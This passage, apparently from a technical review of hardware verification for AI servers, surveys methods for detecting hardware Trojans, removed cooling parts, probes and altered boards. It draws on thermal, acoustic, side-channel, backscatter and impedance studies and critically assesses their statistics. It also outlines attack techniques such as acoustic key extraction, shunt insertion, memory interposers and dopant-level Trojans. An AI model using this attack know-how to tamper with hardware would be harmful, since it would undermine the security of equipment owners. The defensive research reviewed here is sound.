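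Forte and colleagues simulated five circuits, each containing a Trojan, with 4, 16 or 32 sensors and 100 trials for each setting. The filter detected four of the Trojans in every trial, within 37 milliseconds on average, and raised no false alarms on those circuits. Detection could be this fast because silicon warms much faster than a heat sink. These four Trojans changed the circuit's power by between 28% and 72%. The fifth changed it by 1.5%, and the filter failed to detect it. The filter flagged that circuit in 1% to 7% of trials, exactly as often as when the Trojan was dormant.

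They also tried a simpler method that gives each sensor its own threshold and takes a majority vote. With four sensors, its false-positive rate was between 45% and 79% on the four circuits with detectable Trojans. With 16 sensors, the rate fell to zero.

I would not expect these rates to carry over to an accelerator.

The simulation left out process variation, and the percentages are large partly because the circuits are small. A blocked serial port would hardly change the total power of a large processor. The filter also predicts temperature from the designers' expected average power, so a server that switched from idling to AI training could set off the same alarm as a Trojan. Forte and colleagues suggest that a more general statistical model could cover several modes of operation, but they did not test one. Bao, Forte and Srivastava (2015) continued the work in a journal article whose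 main title is also *Temperature Tracking*.

A server's owner could instead predict temperature from measured power. In the earlier example, a 300-watt chip in 25 °C air should settle at 55 °C. If it settles at 70 °C, the thermal resistance has risen from 0.1 to 0.15 kelvins per watt, or the power reading is wrong. A 5% error in the power reading, typical of the cards that Yang and colleagues tested, would shift the prediction by 1.5 degrees. The owner could still notice a serious change in cooling, but the effect of a 1-watt Trojan would be far too small to detect. Dust or a slower fan can also raise the thermal resistance, so a high temperature alone is weak evidence of tampering.

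### Detecting removed cooling parts

*Machine-Learning-based Side-Channel Attack Detection for FPGA SoCs*, by Bauer, Nassar and colleagues at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, addressed this problem on physical boards with a chip that combines processors and reconfigurable circuits. An attacker who wants to steal an encryption key from such a chip often has to modify the board first. To measure the chip's magnetic field up close, the attacker removes the fan, the heat sink and the heat spreader (a metal plate on top of the chip). To measure its power, the attacker inserts a shunt resistor into a supply line. The study tried to detect these modifications, whether or not anyone was taking measurements at the time.

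The method reads five sensors inside the chip, three for temperature and two for supply voltage. It uses no external sensors because an attacker who has the device could manipulate them.

A simple temperature threshold could not reliably detect missing cooling parts. An untampered board in 46 °C air with a heavy background load started and ended the test at nearly the same temperatures as a board without its cooling parts in 30 °C air with no background load. Bauer and colleagues instead switched on a known load for 30 seconds and recorded how the chip responded. The temperature rises faster without the heat sink because there is less material to warm up. Their 15-milliohm shunt in the supply line lowers the supply voltage, which is about 0.85 volts, by 15 millivolts for each extra amp.

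The researchers first measured two intact boards of the same type, then removed the cooling parts from one and added a shunt to the other. They used an oven to vary the air temperature from 24 to 90 °C, and also varied the fan speed and background load. They trained eight kinds of classifier, and the decision tree, which applies a short series of yes-or-no tests, worked best.

| | Cooling parts removed | Shunt added |
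|---|---|---|
| Training recordings | 672 | 88 |
| Test recordings | 168 | 22 |
| Share of test recordings classified correctly | 98.8% | 90.9% |
| False-positive rate on an untampered board of another type | 4.8% | 17% |

The last row is calculated from the accuracy on that board (95.2% and 83%), since every error on an untampered board is a false alarm. The paper doesn't give separate detection and false-positive rates for the original boards. Each accuracy on those boards corresponds to two errors, and two errors in 22 recordings are compatible with a true error rate between about 1% and 29%. The test recordings also came from the same two boards as the training recordings. Someone with many devices should probably expect results closer to the last row, unless they record a reference for each type of board.

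Bauer and colleagues report that the method was just as accurate when they replaced the artificial background load with more realistic circuits, and when they cooled the bare chip with an external fan. They had no chips of different ages, so they could not test whether ageing causes errors. The board's built-in anti-tamper monitors had missed both tampering modifications. The three earlier shunt-detection methods in their comparison had been tried only in simulation.

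The owner of a server accelerator could try something similar by running a fixed program for 30 seconds and comparing the temperature curve with a reference. A chip that draws hundreds of watts would soon slow down or shut off without cooling, so an attacker would have to fit a substitute cooler. The external fan in the Karlsruhe test only roughly approximates one.

### Where a server's sound comes from

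Fans make most of the noise in an air-cooled server. Each passing blade causes a small pulse of air pressure, so a fan produces a tone at

f = (revolutions per minute ÷ 60) × number of blades

*Machine Learning Based Framework for Estimation of Data Center Power* (2020) reports that most data-centre fans have 5 to 7 blades and spin at 2,000 to 6,000 revolutions per minute, which produces tones between about 166 and 700 Hz. Air flowing past the components adds a hiss across many frequencies.

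Fan noise rises steeply with power. In *Why Some Like It Loud*, Islam, Yang and colleagues (2018) studied whether a malicious customer of a shared data centre could estimate the neighbours' power use from fan noise. They recorded four Dell servers in a quiet laboratory and found that noise energy (the sum of the squared sound signal) grew with roughly the 6.8th power of electrical power, so a 10% increase in power nearly doubles the noise energy. Because fans respond to temperature, the noise lagged by about 60 seconds when power jumped from 230 to 845 watts, then overshot before settling. A set of SuperMicro servers did not overshoot, which suggests that each server model needs its own reference.

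Spinning hard disks add a low hum. Pumps in liquid-cooled servers also produce tones, and much of that vibration travels through pipes and metal. These servers have fewer fans or none, so findings about fan noise may not apply to them.

The coils and capacitors in voltage regulators are much quieter, but their sound follows the computation more closely. Genkin and colleagues traced the sound on one old motherboard by spraying the capacitors with coolant one at a time. The sound changed dramatically when they cooled one capacitor, which had a bulging vent, a sign of wear. Older machines generally gave them more useful signals, so a reference recording may go out of date as the parts age.

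The same researchers extracted complete 4096-bit encryption keys from laptops within an hour, using either a mobile phone beside the laptop or a better microphone 4 metres away. This shows that sound can carry detailed information about a computation. It provides little evidence of how well a defender could monitor a server, because the attack relied on specially chosen messages that made a tiny effect repeat thousands of times.

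### Microphones and contact sensors

An ordinary microphone works up to about 20 kHz, which is enough for fans, pumps and disks. Voltage regulators also produce ultrasound. Genkin and colleagues used laboratory microphones that reached 21, 40 and 350 kHz, and those with a wider range were less sensitive. Above a few hundred kilohertz, air absorbs so much of the sound that nothing useful reaches the microphone.

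Cooling vents let sound out of the case, but the moving air also makes noise and can overload the amplifier. Placing the microphone at the edge of the vent, outside the airstream, helps. A microphone can also pick up electromagnetic interference that looks like sound in the recording. To check for this, Genkin and colleagues put a sheet of cork, which blocks sound but not radio waves, in front of their microphone. The signal almost disappeared, so it was sound rather than interference.

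A contact sensor, such as an accelerometer glued to a pump or a server case, measures surface vibration. It picks up less room noise than a microphone, though vibration from neighbouring machines can still reach it through the rack. Its response depends on how firmly it is attached, so it needs a new reference measurement whenever it is refitted.

Machine-room noise can hide even large changes in power. Islam and colleagues repeated their experiment with a rack of 20 servers in a university data centre. When they raised the rack's power from 2.8 to 4 kilowatts, the recorded noise energy hardly changed, because the air conditioner was so loud. Most of the air conditioner's noise was at low frequencies, so they filtered out everything below 200 Hz. The noise energy was then about 1.7 times as high at 4 kilowatts as at 2.8. Their laboratory formula would predict a factor of about 11, so most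 of the remaining sound probably came from sources other than the rack.

### Acoustic tests on servers and other machines

There seems to be no published test of acoustic tamper detection on a server. The closest is a fault-detection test by Wüstrich and colleagues, who put a microphone about 1.5 metres from the equipment in a working data centre with 45 servers and 7 switches. Their software keeps only a chosen frequency band, calculates the sound energy over time and marks an event when the energy crosses a threshold. It correctly marked the moment a server started up and its fans sped up.

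They then unplugged a fan in one server. The server detected the fault and beeped repeatedly at 5,150 Hz, and the software detected each beep through the microphone. Picking up the server's own alarm is useful for maintenance, but it doesn't show that a missing fan can be detected from the change in fan noise. The paper gives no false-positive or detection rates.

Hearing the fan itself would be much harder. If each of the 45 servers had seven fans, like the Dell machines that Islam and colleagues tested, the room would contain 315 fans. Stopping one would reduce their combined noise energy by about 0.3% if all were equally loud at the microphone. A microphone inside each server would be more likely to detect a stopped fan. The patent application *Systems And Methods For Detecting Machine Faults In Network Using Acoustic Monitoring* (DeHaan, Likins and Vidal, 2011) proposed building one into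 the motherboard and sending the recordings to a management server.

Other work uses microphones to detect attacks that use sound. A loud tone at the right frequency can shake a hard disk enough to cause errors, and *On Distributed Sensing and Adversarial Localization of Narrowband Acoustic Sources* (2026) is about locating the source of such a tone near an offshore data centre. Locating the source would reveal an attack from outside, but not altered hardware.

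In the most relevant test for detecting abnormal operation, Arefin and Serwadda (2024, *Music to My Ears*) recorded the sound of a desktop computer's NVIDIA RTX 2060 Super GPU while it ran ten different neural networks for image recognition. They removed the computer's side panel and fixed the GPU's fan speed so that differences in sound would come from other parts. With the microphone 10 cm away, their best classifier identified the network in 85.5% of recordings made on a different day from the training data, compared with 10% for guessing. The same classifier's accuracy was 63.5% at 60 cm and 49% at 120 cm.

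Arefin and Serwadda's classifier did much worse on networks it had not been trained on. When it had to identify only the family of a new variant, the best accuracy on the desktop was 42%, compared with 11% for guessing. A verifier looking for undeclared work would face this harder task, in a room full of other machines and with fans that change speed.

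## Inspecting chips for altered circuits

In simulations by Forte and colleagues, a temperature filter missed a Trojan that changed its circuit's power by 1.5%. Most of the Trojans in power and electromagnetic experiments are about that size or smaller, and many stay dormant throughout the test.

A typical Trojan has a trigger, which detects a rare condition in the original circuit's signals, and a payload, which does the damage once that condition occurs. AES-T1800, from the public Trust-Hub collection of test Trojans, is built into an AES encryption circuit and activates when it receives one particular 128-bit value. An inspector trying a billion random inputs a second would need about 10²² years to find that value, so detecting the Trojan by checking the chip's outputs is impractical. But the trigger's gates connect to the circuit's input wires, and some of these gates switch whenever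 the signals on those wires change. Power and electromagnetic tests are designed to detect this faint extra activity.

### The test procedure

1. **Choose the inputs.** They should make one part of the chip switch a lot while the rest stays quiet. On a processor, for example, an integer program leaves the floating-point unit idle. Du, Narasimhan and colleagues, in *Self-Referencing*, also prefer inputs that push rarely changing wires to their rare values several times, because designers of triggers tend to choose such wires.
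2. **Record traces.** A trace is the current or the electromagnetic signal over time as the chip processes one input. The inspector repeats each input and averages the traces to reduce noise, with the temperature, supply voltage and clock speed held constant.
3. **Align them.** If the current jumps from 10 to 60 milliamps between two samples, a trace that starts one sample late will show a false difference of 50 milliamps. A common trigger pulse prevents this, or software can shift each trace until it best matches the others. Some methods compare only the strength of each frequency, which hardly changes when the whole trace shifts slightly.
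4. **Remove the variation that good chips share.** The inspector subtracts the average of the reference chips, then discounts the ways in which those chips normally differ from each other.
5. **Test what remains.** If the remainder exceeds the threshold, the inspector flags the chip.

The fourth step is the hard one, and most of the research is about it.

### Small Trojans and the spread between good chips

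Manufactured transistors differ slightly in size and composition, so they switch on at slightly different voltages. Part of this process variation affects a whole chip, part changes gradually across its surface, and part is random from one transistor to the next.

Suppose the current drawn by good chips of some design is normally distributed, with a mean of 100 milliamps and a standard deviation of 2 milliamps. If an inspector flags any chip that draws more than 106 milliamps, which is three standard deviations above the mean, the false-positive rate is 0.13%.

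| Current the Trojan adds | Detection rate |
|---|---|
| 0.1 mA | 0.16% |
| 1 mA | 0.6% |
| 6 mA | 50% |
| 10 mA | 98% |

The inspector would flag a chip with the smallest Trojan barely more often than a clean one. Averaging more measurements would not help, because the chips themselves draw different currents. Lowering the threshold to 102 milliamps would raise the detection rate for the 0.1-milliamp Trojan to 17%, but it would also flag 16% of clean chips.

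*Trojan Detection using IC Fingerprinting*, by Agrawal, Baktir and colleagues (2007), was the founding attempt to get around this. The University of New Mexico's lecture slides *HOST Hardware Trojans III* (2017) describe the method. The inspector records the power or other signals of a few chips during a set of tests and computes a fingerprint that includes the variation between them. The inspector then takes those chips apart layer by layer and compares X-ray scans with the original design. If the chips are unaltered, the fingerprint is valid, and the inspector can test all the other chips against it without damaging them.

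Agrawal and colleagues tried this on simulated power traces from AES and RSA encryption circuits. Their Trojans used either a counter or a comparator as the trigger and took up between 0.01% and 10% of the chip. To imitate process variation, they randomly changed the properties of the simulated gates by up to 2%, 5% or 7.5%.

Simple comparison of the traces could not find the small Trojans, so the researchers used a statistical technique called the Karhunen-Loève expansion. To illustrate the principle with two samples per trace, suppose that an average good chip draws 100 milliamps at the first moment and 50 at the second, and that process variation scales both by the same factor. A slow chip might draw 95 and 47.5, and a fast one 105 and 52.5. A Trojan that adds 1 milliamp at the second moment changes the average chip's currents to 100 and 51. Both numbers are well within the normal range,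 but the first current minus twice the second is now −2, while in every good chip it is zero.

With thousands of samples, the expansion finds such combinations automatically. It computes a set of patterns e₁, e₂ and so on, ordered from the one along which good chips differ most to the one along which they differ least. For a trace x and an average good trace m, the amount of pattern k is

y_k = e_k · (x − m)

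The inspector ignores the first patterns, which mostly contain process variation, and looks for unusually large values in the later ones.

According to the slides, this revealed Trojans three to four orders of magnitude smaller than the chip. Jin and Makris are more cautious in *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Path Delay Fingerprint*. They consider the method useful when the Trojan is relatively large and the process variation relatively low, and expect it to miss small Trojans in complicated designs when the variation reaches 7.5%. The likely reason is that random differences between transistors leave some variation in every pattern. If these differences moved the combined value in the example by 3 milliamps either way, they alone could produce a reading of −2. The experiment left out measurement noise, on the grounds that averaging can remove it.

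### Comparing a chip with itself

A chip with fast transistors usually draws more current as well. An inspector can therefore measure both current and maximum clock speed, and ask whether the chip draws more than its speed predicts. If good chips draw 100 milliamps at a maximum speed of 1 GHz and 110 at 1.05 GHz, a chip that draws 105 milliamps but only reaches 1 GHz is suspicious, although its current alone is normal. Katte and Fernandez (2023), in *A Survey Report on Hardware Trojan Detection by Multiple-Parameter Side-Channel Analysis*, describe this method and define the sensitivity of a current test as

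sensitivity = (I_tampered − I_original) / I_original × 100%

They estimate that a Trojan smaller than 0.1% of the circuit has a negligible effect on supply current. Switching off the parts of the chip not under test reduces I_original, the denominator, which makes the Trojan's share larger.

Du and colleagues do without the speed measurement and compare regions of the same chip. For regions i and j, they calculate

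S_ij = (I_i − I_j) / I_i

If a subtractor draws 50 milliamps and an adder 40, S is 0.2. On a chip that draws 10% more throughout, the currents are 55 and 44, and S is still 0.2. A Trojan that adds 1 milliamp to the subtractor raises S to 0.216. The random part of process variation also shrinks, because each region contains many gates whose differences partly cancel. With 50 gates switching, the relative spread is about a seventh of a single gate's. Variation that changes gradually across the chip does not cancel completely, so the method works best on neighbouring regions.

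In simulations, this method had a detection rate of 94.1% and a false-positive rate of 0.9% for an arithmetic unit, and rates of 93.4% and 2.3% for a digital filter. Each circuit had a Trojan that took up less than 0.01% of its area. Du and colleagues then put a small processor on ten FPGAs from the same production lot and added a Trojan that took up 0.08% of the area to two of them. The method identified both altered chips and the region containing the Trojan. But the researchers used all eight clean chips to set the threshold, including the two that served as clean test cases, so this experiment provides little evidence about false positives.

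Leakage current can also reveal dormant circuits. Stopping the clock removes the switching term from the power equation, but a Trojan's transistors still leak. The New Mexico slides describe an experiment by Aarestad and colleagues (2010) that measured leakage at four supply pads at once on 45 real 65-nanometre chips. A Trojan near one pad changes the balance between the four currents. Transistors built into the chips imitated a Trojan's leakage, from 8 to 62 microamps, at nine of the possible positions. The method detected more of these simulated Trojans after the researchers corrected for resistance differences between chips, but the correction requires extra circuits in the design.

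A Trojan can also slow signals down. How easily this is detected can depend more on how the Trojan connects to the circuit than on its size. Jin and Makris simulated 990 clean copies of a DES encryption circuit and 800 with Trojans, and compared 10,432 signal delays in each. They detected every copy containing a four-gate comparator Trojan (0.13% of the circuit), because the comparator adds a gate to a signal's path. A 24-gate counter Trojan was harder to detect, despite being almost six times as large, because it only taps a signal and slows it slightly.

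### Measuring locally

Placing a magnetic probe close to the chip also increases the Trojan's share of the signal. If the probe picks up only a hundredth of the chip's activity, a Trojan that accounts for 0.01% of the total could make up 1% of the reading. But the inspector does not know where the Trojan would be, so the whole chip has to be scanned. With 100 independent positions and a false-positive rate of 0.13% at each, the scan would flag about 13% of clean chips. A scan therefore needs a higher threshold at each position than a single measurement.

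Sensors inside the chip avoid the need to position a probe. Ferraiuolo, Zhang and Tehranipoor (2012), in *Experimental Analysis of a Ring Oscillator Network for Hardware Trojan Detection*, built a network of ring oscillators into 40 chips made with a 90-nanometre process, along with Trojans they could control. When a Trojan draws current, the oscillators nearest to it slow down. Theirs is one of the few experiments on custom chips, whose circuits are fixed at manufacture. Most others use FPGAs, because loading a Trojan into an FPGA is much cheaper than manufacturing an altered chip.

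### Reflected radio signals

The backscattering method of Nguyen and colleagues detects changes in impedance rather than bursts of current. When a gate switches, it connects its output wire to the supply or to ground through a different set of transistors, which changes how the chip reflects radio waves. The burst of current ends almost at once, but the new impedance lasts for the rest of the clock cycle, so more of its effect appears at low multiples of the clock frequency, where measurements are more repeatable.

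The researchers transmitted a steady 3.031 GHz signal at an FPGA running an AES circuit at 20 MHz. The reflection contains extra peaks at 3.031 GHz plus 20 MHz, plus 40 MHz and so on. They measured 35 of these peaks and divided each after the first by the one before it, which gave 34 ratios. Moving the probe changes all the peaks by about the same factor, so the ratios hardly change, which largely removes the need to refit the probe in exactly the same place.

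For a new measurement with ratios R_m, the score is

D = Σ |R_m − r_m|

where r_m is the average of ratio m on a chip known to be clean. The threshold is the sum of the 34 standard deviations from that clean chip.

The reference came from one FPGA board, and the tests used nine others, with 20 measurements of each circuit on each board. The circuits were a clean one and three versions with dormant Trojans, and all 720 decisions were correct. In a separate comparison, the same analysis applied to ordinary electromagnetic emissions detected only 15% of dormant-Trojan measurements at a threshold with no false positives. A threshold low enough to catch them all would have flagged half of the clean measurements. With the Trojan active, the emissions method detected 70%.

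These are the best results on physical devices in this literature, but they come from only nine boards. The 180 clean measurements are repeats on those boards, and seeing no false positives on nine boards is compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to about 28% of boards. The threshold also leaves little margin, since an average clean measurement already reaches about 80% of it if the errors are normally distributed. Anyone who builds such a tester should set the threshold using several clean chips.

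At full size, the Trojan's trigger takes up 0.27% of the AES circuit. Nguyen and colleagues still detected it every time after shrinking it to 0.15%, but accuracy fell significantly at 0.08%. Shrinking the payload made no noticeable difference, since a dormant payload does not switch. Moving the trigger away from the wires it monitors made it easier to detect because the connections became longer.

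They also found a problem that could affect any experiment on FPGAs. When they added a Trojan to the source code and compiled the design as usual, the software rearranged most of the original circuit, which made the altered design very easy to detect whatever the Trojan's size. To avoid this, they compiled the version with the Trojan first, then deleted the Trojan to make the clean version and left everything else in place. If an experiment did not control the layout, its high detection rate may be mostly due to layout changes rather than the Trojan itself.

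### How to know that the reference chip is clean

All of this assumes that the inspector already has clean chips, which Nguyen and colleagues admit is often unrealistic. In *LASCA*, Vakil, Behnia and colleagues (2020) explain why an inspector cannot simply have one made. Only one or a few factories can produce the most advanced chips, and the inspector may not trust any of them. Even if there is a trusted factory, a small production run usually costs too much. Each factory's process also differs, so a chip from one is a poor reference for chips from another.

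Taking chips apart after measuring them, as Agrawal and colleagues proposed, is the most direct solution. If the factory altered every chip, thoroughly examining one is enough. An attacker who altered only some of them is harder to catch. If 5% of the chips have a Trojan and the inspector takes apart ten at random, there is a 60% chance that all ten are clean. The measurements from those ten would still be a valid reference for testing the rest, as long as they are sensitive enough.

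Comparing regions of one chip reduces the need for golden chips but does not remove it. Du and colleagues still need clean chips, or an accurate simulation, to know what the ratio between two regions should be and how much it normally varies.

Other methods use the design files as the reference. Vakil and colleagues start with the signal delays that design software predicts. Real delays differ from these predictions, partly because factories improve their process after publishing the data that the software uses. The researchers train a small neural network to predict the difference from 48 properties of each signal path, such as the number of gates and the length of the wires. A process change affects all paths systematically, whereas a Trojan affects only a few, so the network should learn the effect of the process change and leave the Trojan's effect as an unexplained delay. The method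 also averages each delay over many chips, which works well when every chip contains the same Trojan. It found close to 90% of the Trojans in simulations of three circuits, but the researchers had no manufactured chips to test it on.

This works only if the design files are trustworthy. If someone inserted the Trojan before the files left the design company, the prediction already includes it. Buyers of accelerators normally don't have access to the files.

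An inspector can also compare the chips in a batch with each other. *A Novel Golden-Chip-Free Clustering Technique Using Backscattering Side Channel* (Nguyen, Yilmaz and colleagues, 2020) describes a way to sort chips into groups by their reflected signals. If a batch splits into two clear groups, the inspector can take apart one chip from each to see what differs. If all the chips have the same Trojan, they may form only one group, which would give no sign of the Trojan.

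### Two methods from 2026

In *PATCH-FFT*, Senevirathne and Rezaei (2026) use the supply current to look for dormant Trojans. In *Reference-Free Spectral Analysis of EM Side-Channels for Always-on Hardware Trojan Detection*, Tahghigh and Salmani (2026) try to find a Trojan without any reference.

| | Dormant Trojans in supply current | Reference-free electromagnetic spectra |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | One FPGA for each Trojan | An AES-128 circuit with and without a Trojan |
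| Trojans | Eight that leak encryption keys | One that is always on |
| Recordings | About 20,000 for each Trojan | 500 with the Trojan and 500 without |
| Result | 89.6% average accuracy when dormant, 92.3% when active | A visible difference between the two circuits |
| False-positive rate | Not given separately | Not given |
| Training and test recordings | From the same device | No training; one comparison |

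Senevirathne and Rezaei convert each power trace into the strengths of 1,251 frequencies and divide these into 79 short bands. They then use a transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models, to look for patterns within and between the bands. The traces come from a public dataset.

Detection accuracy for dormant Trojans ranged from 77.3% to 100%, compared with about 50% for guessing. The three Trojans detected most accurately spread the stolen key over many clock cycles or raise power consumption. According to the paper, their counters keep running before the trigger fires, so they are electrically active even while dormant. The Trojan detected least accurately leaks the key through small changes in leakage current.

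The main weakness is that the training and test traces come from the same FPGA, so the dataset cannot show whether a model trained on one chip works on another. This matters more than the error rate per trace, because an inspector could record thousands of traces from a suspect chip and combine them, which would make a 10% error rate tolerable if the errors were independent. Senevirathne and Rezaei imitated process variation by rescaling the test traces and adding filtered noise, and accuracy on dormant Trojans fell to 80.4% at the highest level of simulated variation. But their software normalises every trace, which cancels the rescaling, and real variation also changes the timing of individual gates.

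They also trained a separate model for each Trojan on examples of that Trojan, which an inspector would not have for an unknown one. The paper does not mention any control of the circuit layout, so the problem that Nguyen and colleagues found may apply. It also uses the label "disabled" both for the class without a Trojan and for dormant Trojans, so it is unclear what the clean recordings contained.

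Tahghigh and Salmani reason that a normal circuit goes through different kinds of activity, while an always-on Trojan keeps adding the same signal. They hold a 1.5 mm probe near the circuit and compute its spectrum over time, using windows of several lengths. For each length, software fits a mixture of bell-shaped clusters to the data and determines how many clusters are needed. In the clean circuit, the number of clusters fell as the window grew longer. With the Trojan, the number was lower and more stable, at about three for medium-length windows.

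This demonstration on one pair of circuits is not yet a test. It sets no threshold for calling a circuit altered, so it has no detection rate. It also depends on a reference more than the title suggests, since clusters can be "fewer and more stable" only relative to the clean circuit. Another clean design might have few, stable clusters simply because it does repetitive work. The method would have to give the right answer on many clean designs before anyone could use it on a chip of unknown origin. *New side-channel and techniques for hardware trojan detection*, a thesis on backscattering, makes a similar criticism of most earlier proposals, which ignore manufacturing variation, use very few test circuits or assume a golden chip.

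### Alterations too small to measure

The percentages in these experiments refer to small circuits. Jin and Makris's DES circuit is equivalent to 3,147 simple gates, so four gates make up 0.13% of it. In an accelerator with 80 billion transistors, 0.13% would be about 100 million transistors, and a Trojan of a few dozen gates would be less than one part in a hundred million. Activating one region at a time and measuring locally would make the Trojan a larger share of the circuitry being measured, but nobody in this literature has tried it on a finished accelerator. The inspector would also have to work around the heat sink and choose inputs without knowing the circuit.

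Some Trojans add hardly any gates. *Survey of Recent Developments for Hardware Trojan Detection* (Jain, Zhou and Guin, 2021) puts analogue Trojans in a separate class from those made of ordinary logic. An analogue trigger can store a small charge where a digital one would need a counter with many gates, so it adds very little switching or leakage and few connections that could change the reflected signal.

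An attacker with access to the factory can even modify a chip while keeping its wiring and number of gates the same. Changing the dopants, the impurities that determine how a transistor conducts, can make an existing transistor behave differently. Any resulting change in current or delay may be far smaller than the normal difference between two good chips, which would make it hard to detect with any of the comparisons above.

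Imaging can find some alterations that electrical tests miss. The inspector removes the chip's layers one by one, photographs each, reconstructs the circuit and compares it with the intended design. An added gate or wire is visible even if it never switches, and process variation does not hide it. Images of the wiring do not show dopants, so finding a dopant change requires a technique sensitive to the silicon's composition or electrical behaviour.

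Imaging also destroys the chip, takes a long time and is expensive. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the chips in a large batch have a Trojan, an inspector would have to take apart 299 randomly chosen chips and find them all clean. For accelerators that cost tens of thousands of dollars each, it makes more sense to image a few and use electrical measurements to look for others that differ from them. Both methods would probably miss a Trojan that is present in only some of the chips and too small to affect the measurements.

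## Detecting added parts, probes and opened server cases

Circuit boards are much easier to tamper with than chips, and an attacker may need only a soldering iron. Harrison, Jessurun and Tehranipoor point out in *SoK*, a review of attacks on boards, that the features an attacker has to change on a board are a hundred to a million times larger than those on a chip. This also helps the inspector, because an extra component takes up a much larger share of a board than a few extra gates do of an accelerator chip.

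But the component may draw no current while it waits, and a wire that copies data from a bus (the set of lines that carries data between chips) may never draw enough to measure. Passive sensing is of little use in these cases. However, everything connected to a board has some capacitance, inductance and resistance, which affect an alternating signal even when the component is inactive. An inspector can therefore send in a known signal and look for a change in the response.

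In 2025, several research teams used interposers, small boards that sit between a processor and its memory module, to defeat the memory encryption of current server processors. Apparently no one has published a test of any method in this section against an interposer. The published experiments on these methods used added or swapped components, measuring probes and metal needles.

### Measuring the impedance of a board's power network

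Almost every component needs power, so the wiring that distributes it reaches almost everywhere on the board. This power network also includes voltage regulators and many capacitors, which steady the supply. An added component changes the network's impedance, but only at some frequencies. A capacitance C has an impedance of

|Z| = 1/(2πfC)

which is large at low frequencies and small at high ones. Zhu, Shan and colleagues (2022), in *PDNPulse*, model the power pins of a small microcontroller, the ATtiny85, as 0.9 nanofarads in series with an inductance of 21 nanohenries and a resistance of 3 ohms. At 1 MHz this comes to about 177 ohms. A power network often has an impedance below 1 ohm, so connecting 177 ohms in parallel hardly changes it. At the resonant frequency

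f = 1/(2π√(LC)) ≈ 37 MHz

the effects of the capacitance and the inductance cancel, which leaves only the 3 ohms. When the researchers connected a real ATtiny85 to a test board, they saw a dip in the impedance at about 30 MHz.

Their inspection has five steps, all with the board switched off:

1. **Choose the voltage domains.** A domain is the part of the board that one regulator supplies. A regulator without power disconnects its domain from the others, so full coverage means measuring every domain.
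2. **Choose the contact points.** They should be spread out and away from large capacitors, whose low impedance would dominate the reading.
3. **Connect and calibrate a vector network analyser.** This instrument sends out a sine wave and measures how much of it comes back or passes through. The researchers built a spring-loaded probe for it that costs about $20.
4. **Sweep the frequency.** They took 1,024 readings between 300 kHz and 3 GHz, both at each contact point and between each pair of points. With n points this gives n(n + 1)/2 curves, so six points give 21.
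5. **Compare the curves with those of genuine boards.**

A network analyser can measure either the reflected or the transmitted signal. Suppose someone inserts a 1-ohm resistor to spy on a chip's current, which raises the impedance Z from 0.2 to 1.2 ohms. With a standard 50-ohm instrument, the reflected share of the signal is (50 − Z)/(50 + Z), which falls from 99.2% to 95.3%. The share that passes the network and reaches a second port is 2Z/(2Z + 50), which rises from 0.8% to 4.6%. The transmitted signal, which Zhu and colleagues measure, therefore shows the change much more clearly.

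Measuring reflection requires only one connection. *ScatterVerif* (Mosavirik, Ganji and colleagues, 2022) verifies whole boards using the signal reflected by their power network. *Counterfeit Chip Detection using Scattering Parameter Analysis* (2023) describes a similar test for single chips, done with a portable analyser. Aged chips reflected differently from new ones in certain frequency bands, so the test can expose recycled parts sold as new.

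In step 5, Zhu and colleagues compare two curves using the Fréchet distance. If a person walks along one curve and a dog along the other, and neither turns back, this distance is the length of the shortest leash that lets both reach the end. It depends on the shape of the whole curve, so a change at any frequency can affect it. They propose a threshold equal to the average distance between genuine boards plus three standard deviations.

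### Results on real boards

Zhu and colleagues tested seven kinds of board.

| Board | Alteration | Genuine and altered boards | Errors with one threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Custom test board | Added microcontroller or 1-ohm resistor | 4, altered with jumpers | None |
| Arduino Due | Three hidden circuits | 5 and 5 | None |
| PYNQ-Z1 | Recycled main chip | 3 and 2 | None |
| PYNQ-Z2 | Recycled main chip | 3 and 2 | Some |
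| MSI computer motherboard | Another model of one transistor | 4 and 3 | None |
| Intel network card | Counterfeit card | 3 and 3 | None |
| Arduino Uno | Boards from other makers | 13 and 26 | None |

"None" means that the researchers found a threshold separating the two groups when they could already see the data from both. The samples are also small, and seeing no false positives on 13 genuine boards is compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to about 21%.

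Two of the three genuine PYNQ-Z2 boards had main chips from week 33 of 2020, and the third had one from week 21. The distance between the third board and the other two was greater than the distance between one of the genuine boards and a board with a recycled chip. A single threshold therefore either flags a genuine board or misses an altered one. The proposed remedy is to collect references from several production batches and see which group a new board most resembles. On the Arduino Uno boards, this worked with four reference boards from each group and three contact points.

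The motherboard result is impressive because the method detected a change to one small transistor among hundreds of components. But all seven motherboards were new, legitimate products from two production lines, and the researchers treated one line as the altered group. For a real buyer, the three boards in that group would have been false positives. Server makers also change suppliers during a product's life, so a buyer would need references for each variant or a list of approved substitutions from the manufacturer.

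Using more contact points made detection much more accurate. On the Arduino Due, accuracy with a single point ranged from 62% to 91%, depending on its position, while every choice of four points gave 100%. In a simulation with the added chip beside some of the board's capacitors, a single point anywhere else on the network gave at most 52.3% accuracy, hardly better than guessing. Measuring between two points on either side of the chip worked better, but accuracy was only 59.3% when they were at opposite ends of the network. Increasing the number of capacitors from 6 to 12 made detection harder still, and a server board has many more than 12.

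Zhu and colleagues also claim, based on simulation, that they can detect an added capacitance of 1.8 femtofarads. This is hard to believe, because even at 3 GHz such a capacitance has an impedance of about 29,000 ohms. Connecting it to a 10-ohm network would change the total impedance by at most 0.03%, far less than the normal difference between two good boards.

The method could also test a network card in its slot, which is more useful to server owners. The researchers touched the probe to a power pin on the unpowered motherboard and could still distinguish the counterfeit cards from the genuine ones, though by a smaller margin.

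The method can miss an implant that has its own power source or takes power from a data line, and it does not cover changes to the data lines themselves. It also flags a board without locating the change. *There's Waldo* (2025) applies explainable AI to impedance measurements to identify the modified component.

Buyers without a genuine board to compare against face the same problem as chip inspectors without a golden chip. *Parasitic Circus* (2024) uses a purpose-built board with 242 components to examine whether a simulation could serve as the reference. The simulation requires the board's design files, which server buyers seldom have.

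Harrison and colleagues criticise the field for measuring success by a few chosen test cases, which differ from paper to paper. They found few physical measurements of how much realistic attacks disturb a board, and knew of no comprehensive study of how much untampered boards vary with manufacture and environment. Without both kinds of data, nobody can say how well a method that works on five Arduinos would work on a delivery of servers.

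### A chip that tests its own board

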